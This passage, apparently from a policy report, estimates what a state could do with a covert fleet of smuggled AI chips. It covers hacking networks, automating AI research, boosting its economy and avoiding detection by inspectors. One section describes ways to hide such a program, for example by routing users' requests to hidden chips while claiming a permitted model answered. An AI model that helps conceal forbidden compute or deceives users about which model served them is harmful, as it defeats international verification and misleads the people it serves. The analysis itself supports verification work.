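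A covert model would therefore be most useful to an attacker soon after models of its class appear, while many old flaws remain unfixed. In those months, even a medium fleet could find more flaws than its operators could use and maintain access to about as many networks as a small, trusted staff could supervise. The number of hidden chips would limit the state more than staffing would if it wanted to maintain access to 100,000 networks or have its best model read everything it stole.

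## Could a hidden fleet automate AI research?

A state with a covert model could have it build a better one, which could then build the next. If this loop ran fast enough, a small secret advantage might become a decisive one. But AI research needs chips both to run the agents that read papers, choose ideas and write code, and to run their experiments, which mostly involve training models and measuring how well they do. A hidden fleet has to divide its chips between these two uses.

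How a state should divide its chips between running AI agents and running experiments depends on whether reasoning can replace experiments. An agent that reasons for long enough might work out which of 100 ideas is worth testing. But if the ideas all look equally good until someone tests them on a large model, more agents would only lengthen the queue for chips.

### Can thinking replace experiments?

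Economists describe this kind of trade-off with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function. For AI research it is

research effort = (γEʳ + (1 − γ)Lʳ)^(1/r), where r = 1 − 1/σ.

E is the compute available for experiments, L is the amount of thinking done by people or agents, and γ is the weight given to experiments. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. When σ = 1, the formula becomes E^γ × L^(1−γ).

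Suppose γ is one half and both inputs start at 1. The table shows how much research effort rises when a state adds thinking but no experiments.

| Elasticity (σ) | 10 times the thinking | 100 times | 10,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 35 | 3,200 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When σ is 0.5, research effort never quite doubles, however many agents the state runs.

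The elasticity matters even more once agents improve their own algorithms. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use the equation

rate of improvement = θ × A^φ × (research effort)^λ.

A is the quality of the algorithms and θ is a constant. φ reflects whether past progress makes new ideas easier or harder to find, and λ, which is at most 1, allows for wasted effort when many researchers work in parallel. Better algorithms let the same chips run more agents, so L grows while E stays fixed. Whitfill and Wu ask whether progress on the existing hardware could then accelerate without limit. That is close to the position of a state that can't enlarge its hidden fleet without risking discovery.

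If σ is above 1, progress explodes as long as φ + λ exceeds 1, which they consider possible. If σ is below 1, the shortage of experiments caps research effort, so an explosion requires φ alone to exceed 1. They find that implausible, because a constant number of human researchers would then be enough to cause an explosion.

One estimate of σ, which measures how easily compute and researchers can replace each other, uses data on how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their spending between the two from 2014 to 2024. Compute became far cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that decade. The more a company responded by buying extra compute per employee, the easier it must be to substitute one for the other. The estimate, based on 27 yearly observations, is 2.58, which would be good news for a state with few chips.

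That version doesn't account for growth in model size. A company with a bigger model may need bigger experiments, so Whitfill and Wu tried a second version, in which the input is the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run. This is research compute divided by training compute. Frontier models grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, and the estimate of σ was −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra thinking adds nothing.

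So the same data support opposite conclusions, and the data are limited. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they used one press report about OpenAI in 2024 to assume that every company always spent a third as much on research compute as on training. This assumption makes the number of frontier experiments the same for every company in every year, and they acknowledge that it could badly distort the second estimate. The ratio is also doubtful, since Denain and Wu put final training runs at only 9.6% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending that year.

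Later theoretical work has not settled the question. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that extra research labor might add little without more compute for experiments, but leaves that bottleneck out of its model. Much of the answer depends on how well small experiments predict the behavior of large models. If a test at a thousandth of full scale is nearly as informative as a full-scale one, a hidden fleet can run 1,000 times as many useful experiments.

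### A forecast of a million fast researchers

AI 2027's compute forecast, from April 2025, treats experiments as a scarcer input to AI research than labor. It projects that the leading AI company will have 15 million H100e in the last quarter of 2027. The company uses 35% of them for experiments and only 6%, or about 1 million, to run AI researchers. Most of the rest generate training data or train models. The forecast keeps the researchers' share at 6% because a larger share would produce plenty of research labor but leave too few chips for experiments.

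The forecast's summary gives about 1 million copies of a superintelligent model, each thinking 50 times as fast as a person. Its detailed table lists 600,000 copies, each running at 430 tokens a second, which together match the output of 7.4 million standard agents.

In the forecast's example, hardware with the arithmetic power of 100,000 H100s and twice their memory bandwidth can run either 440,000 copies of a very large model at 45 tokens a second each or 1,000 copies at 1,350. Each of the faster copies runs 30 times as fast, but together they produce only a fifteenth as many tokens. A covert program would gain little from the extra speed if its agents spent most of their time waiting for experiments to finish.

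The forecast puts the million copies in December 2027, so only its earlier steps can be checked so far. It was fairly accurate on chips. It put the world's stock at 18 million H100e at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's figures imply about 22 million. It also predicted that the leading company would use an average of 1 million H100e that year, which is consistent with the estimate of 1.7 million for OpenAI in December.

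The forecast's estimates of training compute were much too high. It predicted a model trained with 4 × 10²⁷ operations by February 2026, which is eight times the largest run that Epoch AI lists and more than 40 times the compute used to train most of Anthropic's 2026 models. It may also have underestimated the share of compute used for experiments, which it put at 4% for OpenAI in 2024. Denain and Wu's figures are consistent with a much larger share. A small fleet benefits if frontier models need less training compute than the forecast assumed, but not if finding the right method takes more experiments.

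AI 2027 predicted a superhuman coder in early 2027 and a superhuman AI researcher by that autumn. In a 2026 update, the AI Futures Project wrote that coding agents had improved faster over the previous three to five months than it had expected. But in July, Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote the forecast, expected full automation of AI research by the end of 2028, more than a year later than in AI 2027 (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026).

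At the forecast's rates, the large hidden fleet of 500,000 H100e could run about 300,000 fast copies. Running them would require specialized inference chips, which smugglers are unlikely to supply, and would leave no compute for experiments. The leading company in the forecast has over 5 million H100e for experiments alone.

### How well models choose experiments

A state could make up for some missing chips if its model wasted fewer experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill on eight research problems, such as selecting training data and making models resist hostile prompts. The tested model designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent always wrote the code. Each attempt had up to 40 hours of computing on one H100. Twenty-four human experts, at least two per problem, worked under the same limits, and the best human attempt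 on each problem was the baseline.

Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that baseline (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it could reach the same score in less than half the computing time on the same chip. The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. A year at the faster pace would multiply efficiency by 16.

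One test bears directly on whether thinking can replace experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn made an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, keep thinking between experiments until it had written at least 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. This raised the total cost by 53%. Efficiency rose by a factor of 1.38, but the interval (0.86 to 2.18) includes the possibility of no gain.

At the paper's prices, the extra thinking cost roughly $140 per attempt and saved less than $30 of chip time. If each experiment had used 1,000 chips, saving the same amount of time would have been worth nearly $30,000. Extra thinking therefore pays off most for large experiments, if the gain carries over to that scale.

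Models are also getting better at predicting results, which can make some experiments unnecessary. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 past experiments. Simply guessing that each score will equal the last one gives a baseline error, part of which is unavoidable because repeated runs of the same experiment give different scores. The models have eliminated half of the avoidable part, and would eliminate 90% of it by October 2030 if the trend continues.

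Results on one chip may not carry over to frontier research. The problems were easy to score, and hiding the scoring method on four of them roughly halved the models' efficiency. The quality of the models' final results doubles only every 14.6 months, and its growth has not accelerated. None of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified included a newly invented component, but none of the experts' submissions did either, which weakens this as evidence against the models.

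The benchmark also supplies the problem, whereas a research program has to choose one. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models on comparing pairs of AI safety proposals. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for people. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared proposals that six models wrote from the literature up to 2025 with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but did far worse on concrete approaches. A covert program could leave the choice of problems to a few human experts, but they would have to keep up with thousands of agents.

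Better experiments could also help AI research speed itself up on a fixed number of chips. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, calculate that this requires each extra point on Epoch AI's capabilities index to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate the actual gain at 9%, though they think it has been rising.

That estimate leaves out skill at choosing experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn calculate that progress in a fully automated laboratory could be self-sustaining if this skill is included. But if a third of research spending still went to people, progress would no longer be self-sustaining once experiments took more than about 30% of the budget. They present the result as a naive extrapolation because it assumes that the trend measured on single-chip tasks also holds at the frontier.

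### Ten years to do one year's work

The AI Futures Project modeled a covert project with about 500,000 H100e in its *AI 2040* scenario, in which a deal between the United States and China takes full effect in early 2030. A reader calculated that the project would not reach superintelligence until around 2044, whereas someone reaches it in 2031 in the version of the scenario with an open race. The reader asked why the project should need more than ten years to do one year's work. The plan also requires developers to publish their research, so the covert project could read about nearly every new algorithm.

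The authors replied that compute is a key driver of progress and the covert project has very little of it. About half of the scenario's 200 million H100e are used for AI research. They accept that algorithms will leak to covert projects, but Larsen told another reader that compute doesn't. Their plan therefore has lawful developers improve their models mainly through larger training runs, which a covert project can't copy.

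Larsen also gives the team's best guess about the effect of compute. With a tenth of the compute for research, an intelligence explosion goes six times slower, with an 80% interval from 3.5 to 8. If the same relationship holds for larger differences,

slowdown = (ratio of compute)^0.78.

The exponent is 0.78 because 10^0.78 is about 6. The table applies this formula to a year of work by a faster project.

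| Hidden fleet | Compared with | Ratio | Time to do one year's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 H100e | A company with 15 million | 30 | 14 years (6 to 22) |
| 500,000 H100e | All lawful AI research, with 100 million | 200 | 62 years (18 to 120) |
| 1.5 million H100e | A company with 15 million | 10 | 6 years (3.5 to 8) |

The company in the table is the one AI 2027 describes for the end of 2027. Fourteen years is close to the scenario's figure, so the authors' slow timetable follows from their assumption about compute. The last row uses their median estimate of how much compute China could divert.

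The assumption is a judgment, and Larsen says most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast AI software is improving now. Larsen also says it is an open question how much software progress would slow if regulators limited the largest experiments. The estimate dates from July, before *TasteVal* appeared. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, its estimated chance that better research judgment alone would cause runaway progress rose from 51% to 88%. If that trend holds for large experiments too, the covert project would need less time than the scenario gives it.

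The reply is weaker on published algorithms. The formula applies to a project that does its own research, but a covert project doesn't have to repeat the experiments behind a method that someone else has published. Another reader of the scenario feared that researchers might publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. A third thought this unlikely, arguing that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. If that is right, most published advances will help lawful projects more than covert ones. If not, a covert project could spend years waiting for others to do the compute-intensive research.

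### Dividing the large fleet

In AI 2027, the leading company uses about six chips on experiments for every chip that runs AI researchers. At the same ratio, the large fleet would have about 75,000 H100e (15%) for running AI researchers and 425,000 for experiments.

The next table compares this split with two others. The lower figure for agents is the earlier pessimistic estimate, and the higher one assumes the same model on new chips that are always busy. Each experiment is a training run of 10²⁴ operations, about a hundredth of the size of a frontier run. A single H100 running at 35% of its top speed would take 33,000 days to complete one experiment.

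| Share of chips running agents | Agents, old chips | Agents, new chips | Experiments a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2,500 | 50,000 | 5,200 |
| 15% | 7,500 | 150,000 | 4,700 |
| 50% | 25,000 | 500,000 | 2,800 |

A hidden fleet would run short of experiments long before it ran short of researchers. Even in the pessimistic case, a 15% share is enough to run 7,500 agents, which work as many hours as about 30,000 full-time employees. But each agent could run only one experiment of this size every 19 months, or every 32 years with new chips.

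Whether a hidden fleet could automate AI research depends on the size of the experiments. In the pessimistic case, one agent occupies ten chips and takes a little over an hour and a half to write 200,000 tokens, which uses about 16 chip-hours. If an agent thinks that much before each experiment, the thinking uses more chip time than any experiment that takes less than 16 chip-hours. With new chips, the threshold is under one chip-hour. An experiment of 10²⁴ operations takes about 800,000 chip-hours, so the agents would have to write roughly 10 billion tokens about each one for the thinking to use as much chip time.

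*TasteVal* tested agents on small experiments that each used a single H100. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, of which at most $100 paid for the H100. The rest, almost two-thirds of the total, paid for running the agents. Public prices include the seller's profit, so they overstate the agents' share of actual chip time. Jaffe and Sherburn also cut one agent's cost fivefold in early tests by reusing more of its context. Still, inference may be the scarcer input for a state that can learn what it needs from single-chip experiments.

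A state can move chips between the two uses when one needs more, but it can't easily add chips. In the CES formula, doubling both inputs doubles research effort, whatever the value of σ. So if both projects divide their chips well, a covert project with equally good models and a thirtieth of a rival's chips can put in about a thirtieth of the rival's research effort.

The elasticity σ determines how much the state gains when agents need less compute. If σ is well above 1, the state can gain a great deal by moving chips from experiments to running agents. If σ is near zero and agents do use 15% of the chips, even agents that needed no chips would free only 75,000 H100e for experiments and raise research effort by 18%.

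With the same split, the medium fleet of 10,000 H100s could run about 150 agents, on the pessimistic figures, and 94 of these experiments a year. The small fleet would need nearly six years to complete one, even if it ran no agents, so it could do little more than test other people's published ideas on small models.

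## Could a covert model lift a national economy unseen?

A state might also want to use its covert model for ordinary work, such as writing software, processing tax returns and designing machine parts. This work is continuous, so the gain depends on how many agents the state can keep running. By the earlier estimates, a medium fleet runs between 1,000 and 200,000 standard agents, and a large fleet runs between 50,000 and 10 million. To compare those numbers with a workforce, we need to estimate how much computing it takes to do one person's job.

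### How many tokens make a day's work?

Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month. Epoch AI assumes that 25 of every 26 were input tokens, which leaves about 1 million output tokens a day per employee. Apple reportedly lets some software engineers spend up to $300 a day on AI, which would buy about 5 million output tokens from Claude Opus 4.7 or 25 million from the cheaper Kimi K2.6.

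AI assists these people but doesn't replace them. Doing the whole job might take more tokens, because the model would also have to do the parts people still do themselves. Or it might take fewer, because employees with a generous token allowance probably waste some of it.

Epoch AI used two other measures when it estimated that a company with OpenAI's hardware could match 7 million workers. The first is the speed of human thought, about 380 words a minute, or roughly 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. The second comes from software tests by the evaluation group METR, in which GPT-5 used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on tasks that take a person an hour, or 800,000 to 8 million for a full day.

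A standard agent writes about 21 million tokens in a week without breaks, while a person works five days.

| Measure | Tokens per working day | Workers matched by one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of human thought | 240,000 | 18 |
| Average use at Meta | 1 million | 4 |
| GPT-5 on software tasks | 800,000 to 8 million | 0.5 to 5 |
| Spending limit at Apple | 5 million | 0.8 |

Four workers per agent is a reasonable middle value. It is also roughly the ratio of an agent's weekly hours to those of a full-time job.

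Counting each agent as four workers assumes that the model can do the job. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a November 2026 test in which Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models attempted real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees. The estimate would be fair for whole jobs only if the covert model were better than the best public models of late 2026.

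### How much computing does a brain do?

The other way to estimate the requirement is to start from the human brain. For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods. One method estimates the computing needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce what it does. Another takes the computing needed for a part whose function computers can already approximate, such as the retina, and scales it up to the whole brain. A third uses the brain's energy supply and the laws of physics to set an upper limit.

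Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ operations a second are more likely than not enough to match the brain's abilities, and finds anything from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ plausible. He gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ are needed. These figures assume the right software and enough memory and bandwidth. Carlsmith calls them back-of-the-envelope calculations, and neuroscientists disagree on the answer.

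Epoch AI estimates that 480,000 H100e, nearly the size of the large fleet, perform about 10²⁵ useful operations a day. If a brain requires 10¹⁵ operations a second, that is enough to run about 116,000 brains around the clock, which could do the work of about 490,000 employees working 40 hours a week. Across Carlsmith's plausible range for the brain's requirements, the number of employees runs from about 4,900 to 49 million. If a brain requires 10²¹ operations a second, the whole fleet could not run one.

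Current models use less computing than Carlsmith's central estimate for a brain, which is 10¹⁵ operations a second. A copy of Kimi K2.6 that reads 25 tokens for each one it writes, at 35 written tokens a second, performs about 6 × 10¹³ operations a second, not counting attention, or about a seventeenth of that estimate. No model of that size can yet do everything a person does at a desk, but if one could, office work would require much less computing than Carlsmith's central estimate.

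A single figure per worker also hides large differences between tasks. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI automation affects economic growth, ranks all the tasks in an economy from easiest to hardest for AI. It calculates

digital workers on a task = computing assigned to the task ÷ computing needed per worker.

By default, the easiest tasks need 10¹⁵ operations to replace one worker for a year, and the hardest need a billion times as many. If the large fleet did only tasks halfway up this logarithmic scale, it could do the work of about 115 million people. On tasks nine-tenths of the way up, it could do the work of about 29,000, and on the hardest tasks, fewer than 4,000. These figures are based on the algorithms of early 2025, and better algorithms would raise the worker counts.

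An undertrained model needs more computing for each task. With *GATE*'s default settings, a model with a tenth of the training that a task requires needs 100 times as much inference, compared with 27 times under Ord's rule. A model with less than about a three-hundredth of the required training cannot do the task, however much inference it uses. A state that cut back on training would therefore have fewer AI workers for the tasks where a stronger model matters most.

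### What share of a country's output?

The United States had 135 million full-time workers in 2024, according to *Counting AGIs*. China has roughly 730 million workers of all kinds. Most of the work an agent could take over is office work, and Li and Bye cite an estimate of 100 million knowledge workers in the United States.

More labor does not raise output in proportion, because factories, machines and land stay the same. Epoch AI gives the labor elasticity of output in the United States as about 0.6, which means that 1% more labor yields about 0.6% more output. For larger changes,

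output multiplier = (1 + AI workers ÷ human workers)^0.6.

The table applies this formula to both countries, using a ratio of about four workers per agent. The "demanding" model needs ten times as much compute as Kimi K2.6. The cases with old chips also allow for idle time.

| Fleet and model | Workers matched | Gain in US output | Gain in Chinese output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, old chips, demanding model | 4,200 | 0.002% | 0.0003% |
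| Medium, new chips, demanding model | 84,000 | 0.04% | 0.007% |
| Large, old chips, demanding model | 210,000 | 0.09% | 0.02% |
| Large, new chips, demanding model | 4.2 million | 1.9% | 0.3% |
| Large, new chips, model like Kimi K2.6 | 42 million | 18% | 3.4% |

The small fleet matches about four workers on the pessimistic figures, and about 700 with new chips and a model like Kimi K2.6. For the large fleet, the brain estimate of 490,000 workers falls between the two cases that assume a demanding model.

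The last row would be a remarkable result, but it assumes that a model much weaker than those in Epoch AI's test can take over whole jobs, and it assumes half a million H100e of new chips that are never idle. The other large-fleet cases, which are more believable, give China between 0.02% and 0.3%. A medium fleet has no visible effect on either economy in any case with a demanding model.

The world's open use of AI in 2025 provides a rough check. At the end of that year the world had about 22 million H100e, 44 times the large fleet. A St. Louis Fed estimate quoted by Epoch AI attributes about 1 percentage point of US growth in the first three quarters of 2025, almost 40% of the total, to AI-related investment. But that contribution came from spending on building AI rather than from using it, and overall growth was still only about 2.5%. The models of 2025 were less capable than later ones,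 so this comparison is weak evidence of what a much better model would achieve.

### Work that AI cannot do

The table treats an AI worker as a perfect substitute for an average human worker. But an economy also needs people to lay bricks, repair power lines and look after patients, and extra software doesn't make up for a shortage of them. *GATE* represents this with a substitution parameter, ρ, whose default value of −0.65 corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of about 0.6.

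Suppose AI can do a share f of all tasks, displaced workers cannot move to other tasks, and the AI workers number a times the human workforce. Then

effective labor = (f × (1 + a ÷ f)^ρ + 1 − f)^(1/ρ).

| AI workers, as a share of the workforce | Extra effective labor if AI can do 10% of tasks | If AI can do 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 3.1% | 2.5% | 2.9% |
| 31% | 10% | 20% |
| Unlimited | 18% | 73% |

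Bottlenecks hardly matter for a small addition to the workforce, because the first extra workers are useful wherever they go. So in most of the believable cases for hidden fleets, the shortage of chips limits output long before the shortage of electricians does. But bottlenecks matter much more in the optimistic case for the United States, with AI workers at 31% of the workforce. If AI can do a tenth of all tasks, the gain in output in that case falls from 18% to about 6%.

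A simpler version of the argument applies to knowledge work alone. *AI's most important number has never been measured* uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, to show that however good the models are, output can rise at most fivefold if people must still do a fifth of the work, and at most tenfold if they must do a tenth. A state with too few agents would never reach either limit.

Energy is another bottleneck, because the hidden chips compete for electricity with any factory that expands on their advice.

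Jones and Tonetti find that such weak links slow growth even in an economy that automates in the open. In their model, automation makes US output only 4% higher in 2040 than it would have been without the acceleration, and 19% higher in 2060. *GATE* gives far higher figures. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) report that the world economy in GATE grows by more than 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks. They then added three things that slow growth: developers who cannot capture all the value of their research, uncertain investors, and displaced workers who can't change jobs. With these added, growth was still 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks.

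The two results differ mainly in how fast the economy adds AI workers, and a covert program is poorly placed to add them quickly. In *GATE*, AI raises output, investors put part of the gain into more chips, and the extra chips run more AI workers. A fixed hidden fleet raises output once and adds no further growth unless its software improves. Each time the state reinvests the gain in chips, it risks discovery again. In *GATE*, the best level of world spending on AI in 2025 was $25 trillion, while the whole large fleet costs $20 billion at the paper's price of $40,000 per H100.

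Even keeping a fleet at a constant size means replacing chips that fail. *GATE* assumes that 30% of chips fail each year, based on the Titan supercomputer, whose processors lasted 2.8 years on average. At that rate, a state would have to smuggle in 150,000 H100e a year to maintain the large fleet. Some of Titan's processors failed unusually early, and their replacements lasted longer, so the 30% figure may be too high for newer chips.

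*GATE*'s mechanism is more useful here than its numbers. Epoch AI describes the model's predictions as conditional on its assumptions and its quantitative results as much less reliable than its qualitative ones. Golub, an economist who reviewed the model, called its assumptions about adjustment costs and the cost of various models controversial. Potlogea and Ho think it extremely unlikely that the world economy will grow by 23% in 2027, as the default settings predict. The model leaves out robots and the slow spread of technology, which makes it too optimistic, but it also leaves out all productivity growth unrelated to AI.

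### Broad automation or research?

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that AI will create most of its value by doing ordinary jobs. US output per hour has grown 1.9% a year since 1988, and they calculate that private and public research together accounted for about 0.4 percentage points of that, or about a fifth. Most of the rest came from more equipment per worker, better management and learning on the job. The US also spends about 20 times as much on all labor as on research labor.

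They also doubt that AI will automate research before other work. They judged that just six of the 14 tasks in a medical scientist's job require only abstract reasoning. The others include handling toxic materials and preparing tissue samples. They expect that by the time AI can do all 14, it will already have taken over a large share of routine jobs.

If they are right, a covert program has to give up most of what AI could do for an economy, because broad automation takes more agents than it can run. But their figures also support assigning a small number of agents to research. They put the effect of labor on output at about five times the effect of research, so the elasticity for research is around 0.12. If a state adds agents equal to 1% of its workforce and spreads them across the economy, output rises by 0.6%. If it assigns them to research instead, and researchers earn average pay,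 the research workforce grows by 20%, which eventually raises output by about 2.2%.

So research yields less in total but nearly four times as much per agent, and a state with few chips should care about the yield per agent. Erdil and Barnett concede that automating all research and nothing else would probably add at least a few percentage points a year to growth. The estimate of 2.2% is still generous. The elasticity covers spending on laboratories and equipment as well as people, and agents supply only the thinking. New products take years to reach the market, and part of the benefit goes to other countries.

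### A few sectors with outsized value

A government might not care about total output. A state that fears a blockade or a war would accept no growth in its restaurants and insurance companies in exchange for better chips or more missiles. The chip and missile industries employ few people.

The bottleneck formula supports this choice. When tasks are poor substitutes, an extra worker adds the most where labor is scarcest. With *GATE*'s default value of ρ, a worker who joins a half-staffed task adds about three times as much as one who joins a fully staffed task. Semiconductors may be such a bottleneck for China. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* summarizes an estimate by Daniel Carey that China's economy is 2.7 times as exposed to chip supply disruptions as the American economy.

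A hidden fleet could do the work of many of the world's chip researchers. *GATE* puts the world's spending on hardware research at roughly $100 billion a year, including $5.3 billion at Nvidia and $3.4 billion at ASML, which makes the machines that print circuits on chips. If an engineer costs $200,000 a year, which is a guess, ASML's research budget would pay for 17,000 engineers and the world's for 500,000. A medium fleet of new chips would match 84,000 workers with a demanding model. The large fleet would match 210,000 even with old chips.

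That is a lot of engineering time if the model is as good as the engineers. It would help most with chip design, where engineers work mostly in software and can simulate much of a circuit before anyone makes it. Manufacturing, however, depends on machines, chemicals and experience. *GATE* cites a survey of 635 chip factories, which took 1.6 to 2.2 years, depending on the region, to go from the start of construction to production. A state that cannot buy ASML's best machines would have to build its own, and its agents would spend much of their time waiting for optical parts and test results.

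Arms production is similar. Agents can redesign a missile around parts that are easier to get, or work out why a production line keeps stopping, but they cannot supply explosives or machine tools. A few hundred agents might be enough to find most of the improvements a factory could make in a year, in which case the extra chips needed to run a large fleet instead of a medium one would add little.

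### What outsiders would notice

National accounts are a poor way to detect a covert model. Epoch AI estimates that official statistics have understated US growth by about 0.3 percentage points because they omit most of the income Nvidia generates there. If official figures can omit that much growth from a company as large and well known as Nvidia, a hidden fleet that adds 0.3% to China's output would not stand out, especially as outsiders already doubt China's figures.

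Detailed data can reveal more. Stewart (2026), in the October 8 issue of *The Epoch Brief*, mentions trade statistics suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. Prices could also expose a program. Epoch AI calculated in 2025 that GPT-5 could do a programming task for $1 to $10 that would cost $50 to $100 in an engineer's wages. If a country's firms began to sell engineering or software at a fraction of the usual price, foreign competitors would want to know how. But a state could keep prices up and take the savings as profit.

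Electricity use reveals the chips whatever they are doing, since the large fleet draws about as much power when it runs a ministry's paperwork as when it designs weapons. The volume of network traffic is not much help to inspectors, because a million agents write only about 140 megabytes of text a second, which fits easily on one optical cable. Inspectors would learn more from the number of offices connected to a site.

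Staffing is the most dangerous sign. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six ways to check compliance, three of which rely on people: whistleblower programs, interviews of staff, and ordinary intelligence work. They say that the effectiveness of whistleblower programs depends on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal they are. If each person who knows the secret has a chance p of revealing it in a year, and n people know,

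chance that nobody talks = (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p at one in 10,000, a program that 200 people know about has a 98% chance of staying secret for a year. With 2,000 people the chance is 82%, and with 20,000 it is 14%. A million agents working across an economy could easily have 20,000 users. Erdil and Barnett expect broad automation to be visible to most people anyway, because it would displace workers on a large scale.

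However, the users may not have to know about the covert model. According to a survey by Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos, one in five US workers already gives AI some tasks that a coworker or contractor used to do. Where lawful AI is this common, a state could route requests from an ordinary office assistant to its hidden chips and tell users that a permitted model had answered. Only the operators would know otherwise. But the hidden site would need links to public networks, which foreign intelligence services watch, and answers better than any declared model could give might arouse suspicion. The state would also benefit only from the covert model's advantage over the lawful one, which is probably small for most office work.

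A single organization can avoid most of these problems. A weapons laboratory or a state chip designer already has guards, cleared staff and a private network. It has no customers to notice a fall in prices, and its budget may be secret. It could put a medium fleet in its own buildings and limit knowledge of the model to a few hundred people. Outsiders would eventually see the results, such as a missile with a longer range or a chip that a foreign laboratory takes apart. They could not easily tell from the results alone whether the state had used a forbidden model or had good engineers.

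## How fast does falling inference cost loosen the limit?

The agent counts so far are based on the models and software of 2026. Developers keep finding ways to get the same result with less computing, so the same hidden chips that run 1,000 agents today may run several thousand equally good ones in a few years. The pace is hard to measure because most of the evidence is price data, and prices also fall for reasons that don't help a state with a fixed stock of chips.

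### Why the same result gets cheaper

Four things lower the price of getting an AI model to do a given task. Developers train smaller models that match older, larger ones. Engineers write serving software that gets more tokens out of each chip. Chipmakers sell better chips, and competition makes sellers accept lower profit margins. A state with a hidden fleet of chips benefits from the smaller models and the software. It doesn't benefit from better chips it can't buy, or from lower margins, because it runs the model itself instead of paying a seller to run it.

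Serving software speeds up the model a state already has, but a smaller model has to be trained separately. A state that has stolen one set of weights must either train the smaller model itself or wait for others to publish an equivalent.

### What prices show

In the most widely quoted measurement, Epoch AI tracked the price per token of models that reached a given score on each of six benchmarks. Prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the score. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions fell by a factor of 40 a year. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023, and by December 2024 Phi 4, a small Microsoft model, beat its score for 12 cents per million. The steepest declines came in the last year of the data, and Epoch AI was unsure they would last.

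Falling prices per token can overstate the savings, because newer models often write more tokens to answer the same question. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, instead measures the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games, and finds that it has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, repeats the study's most striking example. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 needed about 30 cents a question to score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a science test. In mid-2026, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for 0.04 cents a question. That is a fall of about 80-fold a year, much faster than the overall trend.

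Studies of the whole market find much slower declines. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu 2026) uses 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models to estimate that the price of a given level of quality halves about once a year. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du 2026) finds that list prices halve every 1.1 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones, with no steady fall for flagships. The estimates differ largely because *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye 2026) tracks the cheapest way to reach each score, while Zhu and Du also count the many models that are poor value. A covert program would pick the cheapest model it could get, so the faster figures fit its situation better.

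All of these estimates depend on benchmarks, which can mislead. When Zhu left out tests whose questions may have leaked into training data, the ranking of models barely changed, but the estimated annual price change shifted by a factor of 1.6.

### Taking out chips and margins

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the causes of falling inference prices. They multiplied archived token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 by the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark. To remove profit margins, they looked at open-weight models alone, since any company can host these and competition should push their prices close to the cost of the chips. They then divided out the fall in hardware prices, about 30% a year.

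The table splits their estimates by cause. Each number is the factor by which that cause cut the price in a year, and multiplying the factors gives their combined effect.

| Cause | Science questions | Competition mathematics | Helps a hidden fleet? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower margins | 1.2 | 2.5 | No |
| Better chips | 1.4 | 1.4 | No |
| Smaller models and better software | 3.2 | 3.3 | Yes |
| All causes | 5.3 | 11.7 | |

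The factor of about 3 is the most useful single number for a hidden fleet, but it is uncertain, with 90% intervals of 1.5 to 6.8 for science and 1.4 to 7.9 for mathematics. It also applies only to models that offered the best value when they were released. Among all open-weight models, the price of a given science score did not fall after Gundlach and colleagues adjusted for cheaper hardware. A state would therefore have to keep switching to new best-value models to get the threefold improvement each year.

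Roodman's newer figure suggests a faster pace. If margins and chips contributed as much to the 13-fold decline as they did in the table, the remaining gain is roughly four to eight times a year. This is only a rough check because the two studies cover different periods and benchmarks.

### Estimates from training

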